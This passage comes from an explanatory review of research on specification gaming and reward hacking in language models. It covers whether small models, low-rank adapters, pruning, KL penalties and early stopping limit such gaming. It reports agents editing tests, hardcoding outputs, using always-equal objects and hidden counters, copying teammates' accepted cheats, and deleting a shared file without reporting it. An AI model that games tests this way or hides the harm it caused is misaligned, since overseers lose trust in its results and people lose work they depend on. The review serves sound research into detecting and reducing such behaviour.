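This result is encouraging for anyone considering a small model, because blocking a crude exploit led to honest work rather than a subtler exploit. Crude copying is also easy to detect, since comparing the answer with the hint catches every case. But these were single training runs on one small model, with no larger model for comparison. A larger one might have behaved the same way, because honest answers earned just as much reward as faked ones.

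A small model that never finds an exploit alone may still learn it from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models whose agents could see one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. The cheating carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again with no example in view, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

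Vaid's models are far larger than half a billion parameters, and copying a teammate is different from learning through training. Still, a developer who relies on a small model not finding an exploit should test the model with the exploit clearly visible. If the model then cheats, the size limit was only making the exploit harder to find, and a hint in a prompt or a log file could remove that protection.

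### Tasks that only cheating can pass

SpecBench can count poor engineering as gaming because its tasks have honest solutions that a weak model may fail to reach. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed the honest solutions by changing the tests in two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime. They told each agent to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore broken the rules.

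Across eight models, the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, the most capable, cheated on 76% of tasks in one set based on real software projects. This trend looks like the opposite of the SpecBench result, but it had exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Lack of skill can look like gaming in SpecBench, where a program written honestly but badly creates a gap, and like honesty in ImpossibleBench, where an agent that tries to cheat but bungles the attempt fails the tests. Suppose a strong model tries to cheat on 60% of tasks and succeeds nine times in ten, while a weak one tries on 90% and succeeds three times in ten. Their measured cheating rates in ImpossibleBench would be 54% and 27%, although the weak model tried to cheat more often.

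Some evidence suggests that cheating in ImpossibleBench takes skill. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. They suggest that in a large project, an agent may need time to understand the code before it can take a shortcut. If so, a model too weak to understand the code would have a low cheating rate because it couldn't work out how to cheat.

Stronger models also used crude methods. On one set of tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also used three less obvious methods: special code for particular tests, objects that count as equal to anything, and hidden counters that make a function return different answers to the same input.

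Even with impossible tasks, it can be hard to tell gaming from misunderstanding. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated setting names in a database tool, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent made the test pass and justified the change as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task.

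The instructions mattered at least as much as the model. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed. Under the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems, so agents can cheat much less without becoming less capable.

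Giving agents a formal way to report a flawed task also reduced cheating, but more for some models than others. In another set of tasks, based on real software projects, it cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Including this option in a benchmark would therefore change how the models rank.

### Comparing deployed models

Models released in late 2026 differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

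"Flash" is Google's name for its cheaper models, but these figures don't establish that smaller models cheat more. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not a weak model. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reported that it beat many large frontier models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, at far lower cost. Price is also only a loose guide to the number of parameters, which most developers of such models keep secret.

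Differences between models from the same developer suggest that training affects how often a model cheats. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Small differences mean little, however, because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent freeing up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. An agent could do that to complete its task regardless of the harm, or because it failed to check who was using the file. Anyone using the overall rates to choose a model should look at the individual scenarios to see how much of the cheating might be carelessness.

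*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reduces one source of confusion by counting attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. An automated monitor examined agents' actions in cybersecurity tasks. Every model sometimes attempted to cheat, but there was no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that the way developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. A trend could also be hidden if the monitor missed a larger share of the attempts by stronger models.

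Comparisons across developers can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training, because both change at once. Suppose one company removes most of the exploits from its training tasks, so that its models cheat in 4% of runs at every size, while another company's models cheat in 40% at every size. If the first company sells mainly large models and the second mainly small ones, cheating will appear to fall with size across all their models, even though size has no effect. If the companies swapped product ranges, cheating would appear to rise with size.

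A fair test of model size would compare models from one family with the same training, instructions and tools. Even then, the result might hold for only one kind of task, since the correlations Eshuijs and colleagues found changed sign between environments. Gray Swan and AISI test finished models without training them further, so their results may not predict what a model will learn from a developer's own flawed reward.

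## Limiting the weights: low-rank adapters, pruning and sparsity

Developers can also restrict what training does to a model without using a smaller one. A low-rank adapter confines the changes to a few directions, while pruning and sparse training set most of the weights to zero. These limits are easier to study than model size because an experimenter can vary them while keeping the same starting model, safety training and reward.

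### What a low-rank adapter restricts

Most of a language model's parameters belong to large matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers x, which represents part of the text so far, and turns it into a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in W. A low-rank adapter leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA.

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, count (m + n)r trainable numbers instead of mn. A 4096 by 4096 matrix gives these totals:

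| Training method | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| Rank 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds γ(a·x)b to the matrix's output. The number a·x measures how strongly the input points along a, and the adapter moves the output along b in proportion. Each extra rank adds another pair of a and b. If a·x is large when a test file is present, and moving the output along b makes the model more likely to write a lookup table, then that one pair would make hardcoding more likely whenever tests are visible.

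The rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change the output, but not the size of the change. Doubling b doubles the change and leaves the rank at 1.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argued that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to store. After each attempt at a task, called an episode, the usual methods change the weights by the direction that makes the attempt more likely, multiplied by the advantage, which is how far the score was above or below average.

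S depends on the model and the attempt but not on the reward function, so all the information in an update about what earns reward comes from the advantage, a single number. If an attempt can only pass or fail, that number carries at most about one bit. Supervised training, where the model learns to imitate an example text, supplies roughly one bit per token, so a thousand-token example carries about a thousand times as much.

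In one of the lab's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. Rank-1 adapters on all the model's matrices have about 3 million parameters in total. Earlier research had found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapters could store almost 20 times as much information as training could supply.

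The experiments supported the argument. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of maths problems when the learning rate was tuned for each setting. Each training pass with adapters took slightly more than two-thirds of the computation needed for full fine-tuning. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

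One bit per episode is an upper limit. If one episode in a hundred passes, each supplies about 0.08 bits on average, and if none passes, the model learns nothing. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may apply only to this family of algorithms.

More importantly for gaming, the argument is about the amount of information needed about the reward, not the complexity of the behaviour. Suppose a model can already write both an honest program and a lookup table. It needs only one bit to learn which earns more. Even if the lookup table were one of a thousand strategies the model might try, picking it out would take only about ten bits.

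An adapter too small to learn the exploit may also be too small to learn the task, since either may take only a few bits to learn. A rank limit could block the exploit while still allowing the model to learn the task only if the exploit required much more new learning, which is unlikely for an exploit as simple as copying test answers.

### Training 13 parameters

Even rank 1 is a loose limit, because adapters can be made far smaller. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which combines directions already present in the frozen weights according to fixed random patterns. It trains only the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same few strengths.

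Training only 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold at most 208 bits, so most of the improvement required no more information than that. The model made about 90,000 attempts in training, and the limit of one bit per attempt would have allowed about 90,000 bits.

On harder problems, the smallest adapters were somewhat less accurate than full fine-tuning. Average scores on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% before training to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%.

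Morris and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so their results are not direct evidence about gaming. But if a few hundred bits can improve a model's mathematics this much, they can probably also encode a preference for an exploit the model can already carry out. The adapter seems to draw on existing skills more than it adds new ones. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to reach a given share of their best performance, so a fixed cap would restrict larger models less.

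Other studies differ on how much a low rank reduces performance. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that policies improved as the rank rose, as judged by a language model. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), the average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 at every rank from 8 to 128. *Tina* used adapters to train a 1.5B model that was competitive with other reasoning models built on the same base and cost much less to train.

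### A collapse at high rank that was not gaming

A rank sweep from 2026 looks at first like strong evidence for small adapters. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on very difficult maths problems:

| Rank | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 32 | 87 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
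| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

The drop in accuracy between ranks 64 and 128 resembles the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found, but it was not gaming, because accuracy was the main part of the reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a well-formed response earned up to 0.75 more.

They might still have earned the formatting points, but those were worth at most 0.75 per response, less than the 0.79 that the rank-1 policy averaged from correct answers alone. A rank-128 adapter can represent any change that a rank-1 adapter can, by setting its other 127 pairs to zero, so a better-scoring policy was available and training did not reach it.

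The training curves also point to an optimisation failure. Kazakov and Javat published them for runs with larger batches, in which each update used more attempts. Accuracy at ranks 64, 128 and 256 stayed near the floor throughout. Those policies never learned the task, whereas a policy that turns to an exploit often does well at the task first.

This conflicts with results from Thinking Machines Lab, which saw no such collapse at high rank, including, according to Kazakov and Javat, at rank 128 on the same base model. The lab tuned the learning rate for each setting, while Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and schedule at every rank and made a single pass through the problems. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

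They ruled out two simpler explanations. Larger batches should make updates less noisy, but doubling the batch size cut accuracy at rank 64 from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave almost the same result. The larger batch also halved the number of updates, but a rank-8 adapter still reached 64.0% under the same conditions. Making more attempts at each problem raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%. Since *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* found no collapse at rank 128 on a smaller model, the cause is probably the combination of rank and training recipe.

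The gradual decline from 79.3% to 73.1% may be random variation between runs, because most ranks had only one run and full fine-tuning on the same problems gave accuracies from 64.5% to 77.7% across three seeds.

Rank is also an imperfect measure of the capacity that training uses. Kazakov and Javat estimated that most of each adapter's change lay in about 14 directions at rank 64 and only 18 at rank 256.

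### Rank and distance from the reference policy

A low rank might reduce gaming indirectly, by keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two. For a network with a single layer, and ignoring smaller terms, the bound is

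KL ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(rk) (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖).

Here k is the number of inputs, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes that training makes to them. The symbol ‖·‖ is a matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. With everything else fixed, μ grows with the square root of the rank. For example, if μ is 0.1 at rank 1, it is 0.4 at rank 16, and the ceiling on the KL divergence rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

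The theorem gives only weak support for using a low rank. A higher upper bound does not mean that the policy will move further. The factor √r also comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the effect of a rank-r matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That norm can be as much as √r times the spectral norm, which already bounds the matrix's effect on any input, so the proof does not need the extra factor. Without it, rank matters only through the sizes of the adapter's matrices.

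Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as intuition, not as a guarantee for real language models, where small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones. Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 3B parameters on GSM8K at ranks from 4 to 128. Accuracy hardly changed with rank, but the KL divergence rose in all three families and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below.

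They also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on the Gemma model. Under full fine-tuning, the reward fell to zero without a KL penalty and ended at 3 with one. The adapter scored just under 4 with or without the penalty. This fits an older result in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), where rank-8 adapters trained successfully without any penalty.

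In the Gemma comparison, the reward that fell to zero was the one used in training, so this was another optimisation failure and does not show that the adapter prevented gaming. The comparison may also have favoured the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If both Gemma runs used the same rate, full fine-tuning probably made much more aggressive changes.

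A low KL divergence also does not rule out gaming. If the starting model already uses an exploit fairly often, training can make the exploit more common without changing the policy much.

### Gaming at every rank

The most direct evidence about rank and gaming comes from *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student's final report for a Stanford course in 2026. The student, Gernitis, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems at five LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, running each setup three times.

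Some runs used an outcome reward, given only for a correct final answer. Others used a process reward, given for each line of reasoning. A separate model, without access to the correct answer, rated how likely each line was to belong to a correct solution. A policy could therefore earn process reward by writing plausible lines without finishing the problem.

| Rank | Final accuracy, outcome reward | Peak accuracy, process reward | Final accuracy, process reward |
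|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | About 0% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | About 0% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | About 0% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | About 0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | About 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | About 0% |

Before training, accuracy was 37.5%. Under the process reward it rose for the first 20 to 40 steps, then collapsed at every rank. The responses grew longer until they reached the length limit and no longer contained an answer. Limiting the adapter to rank 1 did not prevent the collapse, even though a rank-1 adapter was large enough to learn the task under the outcome reward.

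Instability also played a part. The process reward adds up the scores of all the remaining lines, which made the training signal at its peak about nine times as large as under a more stable reward. The peak came around step 28, well before the responses reached the limit. Gernitis argues that the oversized updates drove the policy towards the exploit. The report tracks accuracy, length and the size of the training signal, but not the process reward. Gaming this reward would produce long responses without answers, but a policy damaged by oversized updates might produce them too.

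Gernitis also tested the information argument by rewarding the model for every token that matched a larger model's preferences. This reward supplies far more information per episode, so higher ranks should have helped if storage space was the constraint. Yet final accuracy was between 41% and 45% at every rank, and 42% with full fine-tuning. With only 100 test problems, differences of about five points could be noise, but there was no sign of a large benefit from higher rank.

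Adapters have not prevented gaming in other experiments either. In a study by Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, chatbots trained with adapters learned to exploit gameable users.

### Choosing the directions

A limit on the number of directions does not determine which ones training uses. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose the directions in advance. They first gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct brief supervised training on clean data and recorded how each weight matrix changed. From each change they extracted the one, five or ten strongest output directions. During reinforcement learning, they discarded any part of an update that lay outside these trusted directions.

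For example, suppose a matrix has two output directions and clean training used only the first. If the reward now favours a change of 0.3 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, the method keeps only the first change. If the exploit depends on the second direction, training cannot strengthen it through this matrix, however much reward the exploit would earn.

The task was to solve maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps as the model learned to use the loophole. The true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured with the loophole removed, developed as follows:

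| Training method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With one trusted direction per matrix, the proxy reward stayed below the level associated with gaming for all 400 steps. Policies with five or ten directions began gaming at about step 200. Judging by the batch size, two passes through the data took roughly 190 steps, so the last column probably shows these policies shortly before they began to game the reward.

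In this experiment, gaming began later when training could use fewer directions. But the student project's rank-1 adapters, whose directions were learned during training, failed as quickly as full fine-tuning. The two experiments used different models and rewards, but together they suggest that the choice of directions available to training matters more than their number.

The directions may not have to be trusted ones, because discarding most of each update could delay any change in behaviour, including gaming. Deng and colleagues did not test an equal number of random directions, which would have shown how much of the delay came from the clean data. The method also requires clean examples of the task, and it could prevent a policy from learning a skill that those examples do not cover.

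Neither experiment reports the hack rate at each rank, and no published study seems to have measured it. A good test would meet the same standards as a sweep over policy size. It should also include a task the starting model cannot already do, since a low rank is most likely to matter there, according to the information argument.

### Broad changes from a single direction

Emergent misalignment is another reason not to treat a low rank as a safeguard. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can cause it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the effect with rank-1 adapters on nine layers of a 14B model.

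Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on the same 14B model, but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, but much of this rapid recovery disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths.

These models were imitating bad examples, not exploiting a reward, so this is not specification gaming. Still, it shows that one direction can be enough to change a model's behaviour across many subjects. Rao and colleagues also used a much larger scaling factor for their rank-1 adapter than for a rank-32 adapter, which illustrates how an adapter with few directions can compensate by moving further along them.

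A tight limit might even make broad misbehaviour more likely. Cundy (2025) suggests in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that a small adapter has little room to learn a narrow rule, such as writing insecure code only when the user asks for code. Strengthening a general tendency to be malicious may take less capacity. A very small adapter would learn too little to cause much harm, and a large one could learn the narrow rule, so misalignment should be highest at intermediate sizes.

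Cundy trained a 32B coding model on insecure code using adapters of 18 different ranks, from 2 to 512, and average misalignment did peak near rank 50. However, only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at high ranks. If the explanation is right, a small adapter trained on a gameable reward might learn a general tendency to cheat while a larger one would learn a single trick, but nobody seems to have tested this.

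### Pruning

The simplest way to prune a trained network is to set the weights that are smallest in magnitude to zero, often with further training to recover lost accuracy.

Small weights can matter on unusual inputs. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.05 and −0.02, and pruning removes the last two. When all four inputs are 1, the output changes only from 0.23 to 0.20. But if the third input is 10 and the others are 0, the output falls from 0.5 to 0. If such inputs are rare, average performance will hardly change.

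In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in image classifiers. Pruned networks had almost the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved differently on a small subset of images. These images tended to be atypical or to come from poorly represented parts of the data.

This makes the effect of pruning on gaming hard to predict. Pruning might remove an exploit that a policy uses only in rare situations, but it might also remove a rarely used safeguard, such as refusing to edit a test file. If a safeguard matters in 0.5% of tasks and pruning removes it, the average score falls by at most half a point, and might rise if the proxy rewards the resulting behaviour.

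An exploit that the policy uses all the time is more likely to survive pruning than one it uses rarely. Developers usually prune as far as they can without losing performance, so if they measure performance with the proxy reward, they will keep the weights that the exploit depends on. They should therefore use the true reward to choose how much to prune, and test rare situations separately.

### Training with few nonzero weights

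Developers can instead restrict training to a small share of the weights. This may limit the model less than it seems, because reinforcement learning already leaves most weights almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. When they trained just those weights and froze the rest, they obtained nearly the same model. If the original run had learned an exploit, a repeat that trained only those weights would probably learn it too.

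The changes were sparse but not low-rank, and the two properties are independent. The 4096 by 4096 identity matrix has only 4,096 nonzero entries, yet its rank is 4,096. A rank-1 matrix of the same size can have all 16.8 million entries nonzero. A result about low-rank adapters therefore cannot replace a test of sparse training.

A stricter approach keeps most of the model's weights at zero throughout training. OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) to make models easier to understand. Because the models had so few connections, researchers could isolate the small circuits behind simple behaviours, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

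OpenAI estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a model that would normally cost $10,000 to train would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

No published study seems to have measured hack rates at different levels of sparsity, either for pruned models or for models trained with few nonzero weights. Sparse training could still help with gaming that is hard to detect from a model's behaviour, because researchers might be able to find the circuit behind an exploit. But OpenAI traced only simple behaviours in small sparse models, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model capable enough to find complicated exploits.

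## Limiting the optimisation: KL penalties, early stopping and reasoning budgets

Cutting the number of trainable weights does not reliably prevent specification gaming, because an exploit can be as easy to learn as the intended task. Developers more often leave every weight trainable and restrict how far training or search can push the policy. These limits work only if they stop the policy before it reaches the exploit, and a limit that stops it too soon blocks useful learning.

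### KL divergence and the penalised objective

Most of these limits measure how far the policy has moved by its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀, this is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum covers every possible output y. Each term compares the two policies' chances of producing an output, weighted by how often the trained policy produces it. The result is zero when the policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

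Suppose a reference policy writes an honest program 99% of the time and a lookup table 1% of the time. If training raises the table's share to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the table had started at one output in a million, reaching 50% would take about 6.2 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore restricts an exploit much more if the reference policy almost never uses it than if the policy already uses it occasionally.

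Developers usually apply the limit as a penalty. Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL,

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

### Where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

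If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the true reward gained since the start, these curves fit their results:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that rise.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd.

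With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2. That is 4 nats, or the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at d = e², about 7.4, with a gain of 1.48:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
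| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | Out of reach | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | Out of reach | 1.24 |

Best-of-n sampling can't reach the last two rows, because a divergence of 55 nats would take more than 10²⁴ answers. The example follows the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak but peaked higher. A developer who applied the best budget for best-of-n sampling, 4 nats, to reinforcement learning would miss more than a third of the available gain.

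Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The peak also depends on the quality of the proxy. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, which moves the peak much further out in reinforcement learning. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and doubles the gain. A budget that suits one reward model may therefore be much too tight or too loose for another. However, the best budget hardly changed between the two policy sizes in the study.

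Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model during a run. Splitting the same total distance into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the gain by b × d × log k. In the example, four stages would add about 2 to the original gain of 1.48. This assumes that a and b are the same in every stage and that the stages' distances sum to the total.

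KL divergence is a rough measure of optimisation pressure. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially while keeping divergence low.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy with several KL penalty strengths to see whether the penalty improves this trade-off. The true reward at any given divergence was the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much like stopping the run earlier.

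The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. The gap between them therefore widened, and the proxy score became a more misleading guide to quality. For this reason, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already discourages large changes from the policy's recent versions, which slows the policy's drift from its starting point. An explicit penalty might help more with an algorithm that doesn't do this.

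A penalty can still be more convenient than a fixed stopping time, because the policy settles without anyone choosing when to stop. But someone has to choose β, and the proxy reward can't show which value is best.

### Deciding when to stop

The most direct way to choose a stopping point is to measure true reward at intervals and keep the best version of the policy. In the coding experiment with a flawed test script, this would have kept a 14B model that passed 49% of the complete tests instead of one that passed 12%. Developers then need a second held-out set of tests to evaluate the version they keep, because the first set was used to select it.

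When true reward is too expensive to measure repeatedly, developers need a stopping rule based on the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derive one from geometry, using the policy's visit counts as its coordinates. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a boundary of the possible visit counts. It then follows the boundary, and each new boundary turns it further from the original direction, so the proxy rises less per unit of distance.

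Suppose training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's. In the worst case, training moves at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward's direction. True reward still rises if that angle is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's current rate of gain as a fraction of its highest possible rate, the rule is to stop training when that fraction falls below sin θ.

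For example, if θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the rate falls below half its maximum. A run whose successive stages have rates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would stop before the fourth stage.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to prevent a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops a run that would have continued to improve.

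The guarantee also requires an upper bound on θ. If the developer's estimate is too low, the policy may game the proxy as badly as it would have without the rule. If the developer sets a cautious bound of 60 degrees, training must stop when the rate falls below 87% of its maximum, which could happen at the first turn. Estimating visit counts in large environments takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results, so the rule is hard to apply to language models.

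For reward models trained on human preferences, the amount of data offers another guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how true reward depends on both the divergence budget, K, and the number of preference comparisons, M. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that

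gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy with a divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it optimises the true reward perfectly. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and here N is about 2pM.

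With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data cap the gain at 3.9σ, equivalent to a divergence budget of 7.6 nats. Ten times as much data would raise the cap to 4.5σ, or 9.9 nats, which is only 14% more gain. A larger divergence budget can't raise this cap, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks overoptimisation. They recommend increasing the budget in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

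This advice is better for adjusting a budget than for choosing one, because p is an idealisation that developers can't easily measure. The matching proof that a policy can achieve such gains also uses a smaller quantity, log(p√(2M)), which is only 1.5 nats in the example, so the theory leaves a wide range between 1.5 and 7.6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward available from best-of-n sampling grew almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain log M curve explained 99.0%, so the data barely separated the two. The square root's better fit was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they do not show that the law holds when reinforcement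 learning changes the policy's weights.

### When a tiny divergence permits an enormous proxy reward

How well a KL limit works also depends on how extreme the errors in the reward can be. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

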